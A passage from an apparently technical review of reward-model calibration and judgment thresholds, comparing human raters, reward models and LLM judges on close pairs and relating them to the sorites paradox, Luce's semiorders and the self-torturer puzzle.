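Good accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either, although the two often go together. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested models from RewardBench 2 on prompts with four answers, converting the scores into the probability that each answer is best. Better calibrated models tended to rank higher on the benchmark, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is less informative in these tasks because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.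 Their analysis omits the Ties prompts because these have no single best answer, so it provides no evidence about equally good outputs.

### Causes of miscalibration near zero

If raters settle ties at random, a reward model that memorises their labels will be overconfident. Discarding ties can exaggerate preferences in calibration data, as it does in training data. Suppose that at a certain reward gap, raters call 30% of pairs ties and choose the higher-scoring output in 80% of the others. If the ties would split evenly in a forced choice, a temperature fitted without them would be about a third too small.

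**Disagreement between raters.** A reward model's probabilities are calibrated for a particular population. Suppose half the raters choose the more detailed output 88% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time. The overall rate is 57%, so a well-calibrated reward model will predict a nearly even split. If 80% of the eventual users are of the type that likes detail, users overall will choose the more detailed output 76% of the time, and the model's prediction will be too low. Bai and colleagues accordingly limit their claim about calibration to users whom their crowdworkers represent well.

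**Prompts with different scales.** Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does no harm, but a difference in spread between prompts does. Suppose the right temperature is 2 for factual questions and 8 for poems. At a gap of 3, people prefer the higher-scoring output 82% of the time for factual questions and 59% for poems. In an equal mixture, the rate is 71%. A single temperature of 3.4 fits that rate but is wrong for both kinds of prompt. The gap at which people prefer the higher-scoring output 75% of the time is 2.2 for factual questions and 8.8 for poems.

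Thies and colleagues give a similar example with weather forecasts. Forecasts in two seasons both put the chance of rain at 30%, but it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other. The forecasts look calibrated when the seasons are pooled. Some evidence suggests that reward models vary in this way between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) compared the reward scores and ranks of 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relationship differed between prompts, so the same reward gap could separate closely ranked responses on one prompt and distantly ranked ones on another. This test used ranks rather than human choices, so separate reliability diagrams for different kinds of prompts would be more direct evidence.

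Suppose a reward model adds one point to the longer output but is otherwise calibrated, and people don't care about length. For two equally good outputs of different lengths, it will predict that people prefer the longer one 73% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. When the two scores are equal, people will prefer the shorter output 73% of the time, because it must be better in other ways. The ordinary diagram doesn't show this because it counts each pair in both orders, which forces the rate at a zero gap to be 50%. If a developer instead puts the longer output first in every pair, the observed rate at a zero gap will be 27%, and the constant b in σ(aΔ + b) will estimate the size of the length bias.

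Reward models can also favour the outputs of particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by reward scores with those expected from Chatbot Arena ratings, and found that reward models overvalued some language models. A correction based on two language models also improved agreement with human preferences on others, which suggests that the bias has causes common to many models.

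**Outputs that change during training.** Bai and colleagues trust their calibration only for outputs similar to the training data and for scores within the range they tested. Training pushes a language model towards higher scores, where they found worse calibration. They also found lower accuracy when both outputs in a pair had high scores, but this is partly because such pairs have smaller score gaps. The lower accuracy indicates miscalibration only if high-scoring pairs are also less accurate than lower-scoring pairs with the same gap.

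*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a similar failure in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model had written the solution or the problem was harder. Recalibration removed most of this bias. For ordinary reward models, the equivalent is to collect new human comparisons of the current outputs and refit T.

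### Divided people and uncertain models

A predicted preference near 50% may mean that people are divided or indifferent (aleatoric uncertainty), or that the reward model has too little information to predict what people prefer (epistemic uncertainty). More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

One way to separate them is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. *RewardUQ* uses a standard formula that splits the variance of a predicted choice into the variance between models and the average variance within them. Four models whose average prediction is 50% could produce either of these results:

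| Predictions | Variance between models | Variance within models |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

When all four models predict 50%, the choice looks close, and more labels would probably change little. When their predictions differ, the pair is a good candidate for more human judgments. Similar predictions are only moderately reassuring, though, because models built from the same language model and data may all make the same mistake.

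For close pairs, it is important to measure disagreement about the gap, not about each score. Suppose three reward models score the two trial summaries 3.0 and 2.8, 2.0 and 1.8, and 1.0 and 0.8. The scores for each summary have a standard deviation of 1, but the gap is always 0.2. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only when the ranges around the two scores do not overlap. Here the ranges would overlap heavily, even though all three models give the same gap. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem by penalising scores that drift from zero during training, but calculating the spread of the gap directly would be simpler.

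Disagreement among an ensemble's members can represent disagreement among people rather than missing information. Thies and colleagues describe 2025 work by Halpern and colleagues, who train an ensemble so that its members reproduce the spread of opinion among annotators.

Some reward models instead predict a distribution of scores for each output, with a mean and a variance. *RewardUQ* explains that the variance flattens the logistic curve and moves predictions towards 50%. In effect, each pair has its own temperature. A gap of 2 normally implies a preference probability of 88%, but if the gap has a variance of 4, the probability is about 78%.

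Chen and colleagues' model predicts the probability of every rating from 1 to 9. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits as the next piece of text. The probability that output A beats output B is then

P(A > B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · P(B's rating is below s)

This formula leaves out ties. If both outputs are equally likely to score a 6 or a 7, each beats the other 25% of the time and they tie 50% of the time. Comparing the result with a forced choice requires adding half of the tie probability to each output's win probability.

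Chen and colleagues argue that a wide distribution indicates uncertainty and that several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators, but the shape alone can't establish that annotators disagree. If an output's distribution has peaks at 2 and 8, people may be divided, or the output may contain a claim that would deserve an 8 if true and a 2 if false, and the reward model may be unable to determine which it is. Their calibration test doesn't distinguish these cases, but collecting several human judgments of the same output would.

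The formula also treats the two ratings as independent, which is a poor assumption for close pairs. Suppose half the raters give A a 2 and the other half give it an 8, and every rater gives B one point more. Every rater then prefers B. With independent ratings, A is equally likely to get a 2 or an 8, and B a 3 or a 9, so the formula gives B only a 75% chance of winning. It effectively compares one rater's opinion of A with a different rater's opinion of B. A model that reads both outputs together could avoid this error, but its judgment might then depend on the order of the outputs.

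### Whether the preferences track quality

A reward model that predicts 50% for every pair has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because each pair is counted in both orders and so the first output is preferred exactly half the time. The model gets this perfect score without telling any outputs apart, so calibration is only worth reporting together with accuracy.

An accurate and well-calibrated reward model may still reproduce raters' poor judgments. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 60% of the time, the calibrated reward gap in favour of the longer one is 0.41. The model has then predicted the raters' choices correctly, and fitting a temperature will preserve their preference for length.

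Bai and colleagues' reward models confidently preferred the worse answer in three test comparisons. Each time, the better answer was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In the most extreme example, someone asks how American presidential elections work. One reply is an apology for not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models failed because a person wrote the misleading answer, while the training data contained only answers from language models. But crowdworkers might also have preferred the misleading answer, in which case the models would have predicted their choice correctly. Testing this requires pairs whose facts someone has checked independently, such as the trial summaries with planted errors.

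## Whether the threshold depends on who or what is judging

For small edits to summaries, a reward model seems to have nearly the same discrimination threshold as the people whose choices trained it. For other kinds of difference, models and people have different thresholds, and thresholds also vary from person to person.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare thresholds, every human rater and reward model has to judge the same pairs and answer the same question. A rater told to judge factual accuracy and a reward model trained on ratings of general helpfulness may rank two summaries differently even if both detect every difference between the summaries.

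The comparison also needs a common scale. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of how reward models and LLM judges respond to edits in Mandarin text, divides each reward model's average gap by the standard deviation of its scores for the original answers. This puts the reward models on one scale but leaves out people, who only choose between outputs. The log-odds of choosing the better output can be calculated for both. If one discriminator's log-odds are twice another's on the same pairs, its threshold is half as large under the Bradley-Terry model.

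A person and a reward model can both judge 80% of pairs correctly but differ in whether asking again helps. The person may have an 80% chance of being right on every pair, in which case a second answer would be useful. The reward model will repeat its mistakes.

Finally, the standard for which output is better must not come from one of the judges being compared. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Dropping pairs where a language model's judgment differs from the label may leave those that similar models already get right. The study compares this procedure with individual judgments from about 20 crowd workers on each of 348 pairs and from 12 native speakers of Quebec French on each of 1,693 pairs.

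### Small edits to summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test that meets most of these conditions. They hired labelers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on the choices. They then asked labelers to improve existing summaries with minimal edits. Other labelers, who did not know which version was edited, preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 82.8% of the time.

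The paper's appendix gives slightly different averages and separates edits that shortened the summary from edits that lengthened it. In the table, a is the average of the two log-odds and reflects sensitivity to the improvement, while b is half the difference between them and reflects a preference for the longer version.

| Discriminator | Prefers shorter edit | Prefers longer edit | Improvement (a) | Length (b) |
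|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other labelers | 76.2% | 88.6% | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 66.0% | 89.2% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 63.6% | 86.8% | 1.22 | 0.66 |

On these figures, the larger reward model's threshold is about a sixth higher than the labelers', and the smaller model's is about a third higher. The labelers' preference for longer versions may not be a bias, but both models favor longer versions more strongly on the same edits, and it is hard to see what would justify the difference.

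The person who wrote an edit decided which version was better. That person was one of the labelers whose choices had trained the reward models, so the standard depends on the labelers' shared taste, though not on any one rater's choice. Some edits may also have made a summary worse, in which case even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

Stiennon and colleagues show seven edits of only a few characters or words, drawn at random from those that changed the reward by more than 0.5. The reward rose for six of them. It fell by 0.64 when a labeler changed "friend" to "phone" in a summary where someone smashes the poster's phone and the poster loses "a good friend". All seven changes in reward were between 0.5 and 1.0 in size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, gaps of that size imply preferences of 63% to 73%, just under the threshold. A reward model can thus rank small edits correctly even when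 the gaps between them look negligible.

*Not X, but When* reports a newer test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. It studies the construction "not X but Y", which language models use habitually. An English example would be "This drug is not a cure but a treatment". If the user asked whether the drug was a cure, the denial answers the question, and deleting it loses something. If nobody had mentioned a cure, the sentence may be better without the denial. The researchers took 141 answers where the contrast served a purpose and 159 where it was optional, and reordered the contrast or kept only its affirmative half.

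A judge sensitive to this distinction should penalize the edits more in the first group. The judges' preferences differed between the groups by only −0.002 to 0.006, and every 95% interval included zero. The judges may well have detected each edit, but their preferences did not depend on whether it mattered.

### Whether people and models find the same items hard

Two judges with the same accuracy may make errors on different pairs. In the minimal-edit test, the larger reward model and a labeler chose the same version 76.7% of the time. Given how often each preferred the edit, they would have agreed about 74% of the time if their choices had been unrelated, and up to 98% if they had made errors on the same edits. Noise in single human choices explains part of the gap between 76.7% and 98%, but the overlap in their errors is small.

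Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this question with ratings. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight language models rate the same summaries. They then fitted this model separately to the human ratings and the LLM ratings:

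log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − rater's severity − dimension's severity − difficulty of the step from c to c + 1

"Residual hardness" is the average distance between the actual ratings and the score the fitted model predicts for each. If the model predicts a coherence score of 4 from each of three raters and they give 3, 4 and 5, the hardness is 0.67. If all three give 3, the hardness is 1, even though they agree. Hardness therefore includes any departure from the model's predictions, not only disagreement between raters.

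The table gives Spearman correlations between people and LLM judges, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| People | LLM judges | Quality | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All eight | Seven with at least 7B parameters | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| Three experts | Seven with at least 7B parameters | 0.688 | 0.092 |

In these hardness figures, each dimension of each summary is a separate item. Averaging over a summary's four dimensions raises the first figure to 0.176. Even the larger judges, which rank the summaries much like the experts, have trouble with different items than the experts do.

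Hardness does not measure a threshold, since nobody compared pairs. Estimates from three to eight people are noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If 30% of the variation in each group's hardness values were real, the correlation would be only about 0.3 even if the groups' true values agreed perfectly. Comparing the hardness values from two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could have been.

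Grammar correction provides some evidence that people and LLMs tend to find the same pairs hard to judge. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) asked four people to judge 100 pairs of candidate corrections. Three LLM judges had been unanimous on half of the pairs and had split two to one on the rest. People reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones, a statistically significant difference. When people reached a consensus, it matched the LLM label 77.4% of the time for unanimous pairs and 57.9% for split ones. The difference in consensus rates corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. That is higher than Cong and colleagues found, but disagreement among LLM judges would still be a poor guide to which pairs people find close.

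Difficulty may be easier to predict for whole sets of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with each other on 68.6% of pairs from a small model trained by imitation and 60.4% of pairs from a larger one trained on human feedback. The 6.7B reward model's agreement with labelers fell similarly, from 70.8% to 62.3%. The 60.4% figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the drop in human agreement could be chance.

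### A ratio with confusing labels

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compare the range of quality that LLM judges and people perceive. They use a similar statistical model to estimate the hidden quality of each item, once from a judge's scores and once from people's. Then they calculate

range = median quality of items with the top score − median quality of items with the bottom score

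ratio = LLM judge's range / people's range

Choi and colleagues call a judge with a ratio below 1 "hypersensitive" and one with a ratio above 1 "insensitive". These labels are easy to get backwards, especially because they also describe a ratio above 1 as "amplifying quality differences beyond human perception". "Insensitive" makes sense if the range is the change in quality needed to move a judge from its lowest score to its highest, since a judge with a large range then needs a large change.

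The ratio is above 1 in 136 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion, and it runs from 0.86 to 4.40. A ratio above 1 may only mean that the LLM judge gives extreme scores less often, so these results don't show whether LLM judges have higher or lower thresholds than people. Suppose quality is normally distributed and two judges rank every item perfectly. One gives the top score to the best 10% of items and the bottom score to the worst 10%, so its range is 3.29 standard deviations. The other gives the extreme scores to 30% at each end, so its range is 2.07. The ratio is 1.59, although neither judge would ever misorder a pair.

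A wide range is also of little use if the judge and people are rating different things. The correlations between human and LLM scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images, yet the ratio of 4.40 comes from ratings of edited images. Choi and colleagues suggest that the LLM judges and people may be assessing different aspects of image quality.

### Experts, groups and time

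Cong and colleagues found that the larger language models they used as judges agreed much more closely with the three experts than with the full panel, which included crowd workers. The crowd workers' ratings may have been noisier, but they may also have reflected different priorities. Either way, agreement with language models is a poor measure of human skill.

Stiennon and colleagues' experiment doesn't suggest that being a researcher rather than a hired labeler makes a difference by itself. On pairs from one model, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The labelers had completed paid training with feedback on their choices. But they were judging summaries of everyday posts, and noticing a wrong dose in a summary of a clinical trial may require knowledge that short training can't provide.

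Pooling has a more predictable effect. If each of three independent raters picks the better output with probability p, the majority does so with probability

p² (3 − 2p)

If three raters judge a pair independently and each is right 75% of the time, which is the threshold for a single rater, their majority is right 84% of the time. The majority reaches 75% when each rater is right only 67.4% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.73 instead of 1.10. With 25 raters, a difference of about 0.27 is enough. The threshold therefore depends on the judging procedure, and comparing one rater with a panel's majority is weak evidence of how perceptive the individual raters are.

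Real raters are not fully independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with a researcher from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors were independent and the researcher were always right, the formula would give 81%. The labelers probably shared some errors, and the researchers made some of their own.

Averaging over outputs also improves agreement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges rated 300 samples of model behaviour. Their ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.60 for individual samples and 0.78 after averaging by model. People and LLM judges can therefore agree well about which model is more guarded while often disagreeing about a single answer.

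There is less evidence about the effect of time. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion gives people time to notice what they missed, but it also lets one person persuade another, so the higher agreement may not mean higher accuracy. A direct test would be to have some raters judge the trial summaries with planted errors under a time limit, and others judge them with unlimited time and the trial report.

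### Reversals between dimensions

People and LLM judges also differ in which aspects of quality they find hard to rate. Cong and colleagues counted a rating task as hard for either group if it was harder than the median task for that group.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
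| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The LLM judges' ratings were much less predictable than people's on consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the article, but more predictable on coherence. The gap on consistency was 26.2 points when Cong and colleagues compared only the experts with the larger judges, so neither crowd workers nor the smallest models explain it. Features such as the number of digits and negations partly predicted which summaries were hard for the judges but easy for people, which suggests that the judges' difficulty came partly from checking details.

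*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a similar contrast. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and tests whether a language model agrees with the remaining annotators as well as that person does, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. GPT-4o passed against all three annotators on coherence and against none on consistency, fluency or relevance. This evidence is only partly independent because the summaries again came from SummEval.

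Passing this test does not prove sensitivity. On consistency, a Mistral model passed against everyone even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with people's, while GPT-4o failed against everyone with a correlation of 0.62. That could happen if most summaries deserve the same score and the Mistral model nearly always gives it, so that it matches people on most summaries but misses the few with errors.

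Which of two judges has the lower threshold can therefore depend on the kind of difference, so any comparison of their thresholds must specify it. Suppose one pair of trial summaries differs only in whether the drug "reduces" or "lowers" the number of relapses, and another only in whether the dose is 20 or 200 milligrams. A reward model may give the two wordings clearly different scores, as the specificity results suggest, and the two doses almost the same score. A pharmacist may ignore the wording but notice the wrong dose at once.

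These results rule out a single threshold for all judges, human or model, and all kinds of difference, but they don't show that people are generally more or less sensitive than models. People and models had similar sensitivity in the minimal-edit test, but it covers only one task and models from 2020. Cong and colleagues used judges with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may check facts better. Their study and Choi and colleagues' also use separate ratings, which can't be used to find a 75% point. To settle the question, people and current models would need to make forced choices on the same pairs, with differences of several sizes in each dimension.

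### One person's preference and the average

Even within one dimension, a difference may matter a lot to one user and not at all to most others. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. For each pair, a language model wrote one answer to meet a list of things the user wanted and another to avoid them. Annotators rated both from 1 to 5. On questions about art and entertainment, the two answers averaged 4.94 and 4.55 for factual accuracy, but 4.84 and 1.46 for meeting the user's wishes.

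The best model chose the intended answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, and one small reward model did no better than chance on art and entertainment. By default, the models did not receive the user's history, so they had no information about what that user wanted. Adding the raw history made standard reward models perform worse, because they had not been trained on such information.

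Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in personal fit, but the preferred answers also had higher average ratings on every general measure, and the models may have used that difference. The annotators worked from written lists of the users' wishes, so their ratings show that someone who knows what a user wants can clearly see the difference between the answers. We can only infer that the users themselves would see it as clearly.

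An average can almost hide such a preference. Suppose that one user in 20 relies on a screen reader and prefers an answer without a table by 3 Bradley-Terry units, while everyone else is indifferent. Screen-reader users will choose the answer without the table 95% of the time. Across all users, it will win 52.3% of the votes, an apparent utility difference of 0.09. By Lee's rule, detecting that margin takes about 5,100 judgments from randomly chosen users, compared with about 13 from screen-reader users alone. A reward model that learns the average perfectly will give the two answers almost the same score, and a larger panel of randomly chosen raters will only estimate the same small margin more precisely. To find the preference, a developer has to ask people who use screen readers and analyse their judgments separately.

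## Whether many unnoticeable steps can make a large difference

An answer that wins 52.3% of the votes against a close rival is hardly better on average, but a developer may later replace it with another that is hardly better, and do so repeatedly. Suppose a summary of a clinical trial contains 20 details, such as the dose and the number of patients, and an editor deletes them one at a time, producing a chain of 21 versions. A rater compares each version with the next and calls them equally good every time. But when she compares the full summary with the one that has no details left, she immediately prefers the full one.

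The example has the form of the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains of sand form a heap, and it seems that removing one grain can never turn a heap into something else. But if that is true, we can remove grains one at a time until five are left and still have a heap. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson calls the claim about a single grain a "tolerance principle" and notes that philosophers widely agree that such principles are false, however compelling they seem. Some think there is an exact minimum number of grains that nobody knows, and others think the meaning of "heap" leaves the minimum indeterminate.

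If every pair of neighbouring summaries were equal in quality, all 21 would be, because equality is transitive. Since the first and last versions differ in quality, at least one deletion must have made the summary worse. The rater can still be sincere in every verdict, because two summaries can seem equal to her without being equal.

### Luce's semiorders

Theories of utility generally assume that indifference is transitive, so that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. In the simplest kind of semiorder, every item has a utility u and the person has a fixed threshold, here 1. She prefers X to Y exactly when

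u(X) − u(Y) > 1

and she is indifferent when neither item leads by more than 1. This threshold is a sharp limit, unlike the 75% point on a continuous curve. In Luce's general version, it can vary with the level of utility.

Let A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2.

| Comparison | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | indifferent |
| B and C | 0.6 | indifferent |
| A and C | 1.2 | prefers C |

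Strict preference is transitive here, even though indifference is not. If X's utility exceeds Y's by more than 1 and Y's exceeds Z's by more than 1, then X's exceeds Z's by more than 2, so the person prefers X to Z. A series of strict preferences cannot return to its starting point, because each one leads to an item with lower utility.

The third item, C, also separates the first two. C beats A but only ties with B, so B must have a higher utility than A, although comparing A and B directly could never show this. But an item above both A and B separates them only if its utility is between 1 and 1.6, because a lower one ties with both and a higher one beats both. This range is as wide as the difference between A and B. If they differed by only 0.1, an experimenter would probably have to try many third items before finding one that worked.

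Indirect comparison loses its advantage if raters have no sharp threshold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose B over A 64.6% of the time and C over B equally often, they choose C over A 76.9% of the time. Comparing A and B with C therefore reveals a difference between them, but less efficiently than comparing them directly. For a close pair, the indirect method takes at least four times as many judgments, because the experimenter has to estimate two rates and subtract them. Indirect comparison is most useful when direct comparisons keep ending in ties.

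### A payment at every step

A semiorder alone produces no cycle of preferences, but adding a small reward at each step can create one. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who wears a medical device that sends an electric current through the body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week, the wearer may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it back. At the start of each week, the wearer can freely try all the settings.

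The wearer "cannot feel any difference in comfort between adjacent settings", so taking the money seems sensible every week. But the highest settings are so painful that the wearer would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. The wearer therefore prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

The three items from the semiorder show how the payment creates the cycle. Suppose A, B and C are settings with pain levels of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Without payment, someone who ignores differences in pain of up to 1 is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C. If each setting pays more than the one before, she chooses B over A and C over B for the extra money. She still prefers A to C, because she can't ignore a difference of 1.2 and the money doesn't make up for it.

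Standard decision theory treats cyclic preferences as irrational, but Portmore (2018), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, points out that they are common. A smoker may always prefer to have one more cigarette before quitting, yet prefer quitting now to never quitting. A developer could face the same problem with a series of language model versions, each cheaper or faster than the one before. If testers notice no loss of quality from one version to the next, the developer has a reason to adopt each version but may like the last one less than the first.

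### Whether every step can really be unnoticeable

One reply to the puzzle is that the situation it describes is impossible. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued this in 1997, and *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) develops a similar argument. In it, the self-torturer records how she feels at each setting, for example as "no discomfort", "mild pain" or "great pain". She may feel different at the same setting on different occasions, so each setting has a distribution of reports.

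At least one step must change the distribution, however small the steps are. If every pair of neighbouring settings had exactly the same distribution, setting 1,000 would have the same distribution as setting 0. But Alice feels no pain at 0 and excruciating pain at 1,000.

Voorhoeve and Binmore give an example of such a step:

| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
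| Probability of no discomfort | 82% | 81% |
| Probability of slight discomfort | 18% | 19% |

Alice should ask whether $10,000 is worth being slightly uncomfortable for an extra 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day, for the rest of her life. She may well decide that it is, but she can no longer claim that the step does her no harm.

The argument doesn't require Alice to detect every difference, however small. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare her to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most tiny increases in voltage don't change the display, but if the voltage keeps rising, one such increase will eventually move it from 0 to 1.

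Alice is unlikely to find the changes by experimenting. If the share of reports that mention severe pain rises from 0% to 100% over 1,000 steps, the average step raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Where about half the reports mention severe pain, she would need around five million reports at each of two neighbouring settings to detect a step of that size reliably. The argument shows that at least one step does harm, but not which one, and a single step could do most of the damage.

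Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that the distribution captures what the self-torturer cares about. She may care only about how she feels now, and she may feel no difference now between neighbouring settings even though she would describe them differently at other times. This objection seems weak, because she has to live with the setting permanently. If a higher setting makes severe pain slightly more frequent, she will spend slightly more of her life in severe pain.

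Voorhoeve and Binmore also criticise the idea, which they attribute to Luce, that some changes are too small for anyone ever to detect. Their argument doesn't rule out semiorders, though. In the example with A, B and C, neighbours tie when the person compares them directly but differ in how they compare with the third item. Voorhoeve and Binmore allow for a similar case, in which Alice reports "great pain" 51% of the time at setting 750 and 49% of the time at 751 if each directly follows setting 0, but exactly 50% of the time at both if she only switches between the two. She could then not tell the two settings apart by switching between them, although she reacts to them differently after setting 0.

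The same reasoning applies to a reward model that scores each output separately. If it gives the full trial summary and the stripped one different scores, it must also give different scores to the two outputs in at least one pair of neighbours. But an LLM judge that compares outputs in pairs could rate every pair of neighbours as tied and still prefer the first version to the last.

### Ignoring small costs

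The puzzle remains even if each step makes the pain slightly worse. In Erik Carlson's 1996 version, Alice admits that the next setting may be a little more painful, but thinks that $10,000 far outweighs the difference. She reasons this way every week, and the total pain eventually outweighs the total payment.

Voorhoeve and Binmore explain her reasoning as similarity-based choice, which the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied. When two options differ in several respects, a person first checks whether one is better in every respect. If not, she looks for respects in which the options are similar. If they are similar in only one respect, she ignores that respect and decides by the rest. She uses a further rule only if these steps don't settle the choice.

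An example that Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt from Tversky has three job applicants with scores for intelligence and experience, in multiples of some small amount ε:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

An employer treats two applicants' scores as similar if they differ by no more than ε. When similarity doesn't settle the choice, the employer hires the more intelligent applicant. Applicants x and y have similar intelligence, so the employer prefers x, who has more experience. The employer prefers y to z for the same reason. But x and z aren't similar in either intelligence or experience, so the employer prefers z, who is more intelligent, and the preferences form a cycle.

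This cycle shows that the employer isn't applying fixed weights to intelligence and experience, but it doesn't show which choice was wrong. If a point of intelligence is worth more than two points of experience, z is best and x is worst, so the employer chose wrongly between x and y and between y and z. If it is worth less, x is best and the employer chose wrongly between x and z. The same ambiguity arises when testers prefer each new version to the one before but prefer the original to the latest. They may have wrongly ignored a drawback at each step, or they may have given it too much weight once it became obvious.

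Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that ignoring small differences saves effort and often works well. But they think it is a mistake in Alice's situation, where the drawback she keeps ignoring eventually matters most. When Tversky's participants learned that their choices were intransitive, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest instead comparing each setting with a distant baseline. Alice might need to receive $60,000 for staying at setting 0 to be as good for her as moving to setting 11, which has a prize of $110,000. She might also pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749, which has a prize of $7,490,000. Setting 11 is therefore better for her than 0, and setting 749 is worse.

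This method can't produce a cycle of preferences because it gives every setting a value in dollars. A reward model that gives each output a single score can't produce one either, but its ranking can still be wrong. Similarly, consistent dollar values don't prove that Alice's weekly choices were mistaken.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case where weighing each small risk correctly may not be enough. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000, then someone who smokes 200,000 cigarettes (20 a day for 27 years) has an 86% chance of getting cancer from them. If every cigarette is also equally pleasant and the smoker's preferences are stable, each choice is the same as the last, so standard theory seems to permit only always smoking or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting can also be rational.

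A defender of the standard theory could give the strict but consistent reply that someone who refuses the whole series should also refuse a single cigarette, unless the first few are more enjoyable.

### Judging the choices as a whole

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the series of choices as a whole has to be rational. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article never prevents the writer from finishing, but a writer who always reads one more will not finish. Finishing the book is a "vague project", which requires enough work overall but no work at any particular moment. It also permits the writer to work when reading would be more attractive.

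The self-torturer's two projects are to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. She has to stop at a setting that is acceptable for both, but no particular setting is required. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no choice in it is irrational on its own.

This view fits a strong intuition about single offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has chronic back pain and gets a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, even if his pain is already at a level where the self-torturer should have stopped. Standard theory has to treat Barry and the self-torturer alike, because the money and the extra pain are the same.

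Elson objects that the self-torturer puzzle is still a sorites. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied this because the self-torturer is deciding whether each increase is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that this comparison can also form a sorites. At low settings, another step clearly makes her better off overall, and at high settings it clearly makes her worse off. In between, it is vague which is true. The claim that another step is always worth taking is a tolerance principle, and it is false for the same reason as the tolerance principle about heaps.

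He illustrates this with a precise model in which each setting adds 5 units of utility from money, and the harm from pain grows by about a third per setting:

| Setting | Money | Pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 9.9 | 30.1 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 12 | 60 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

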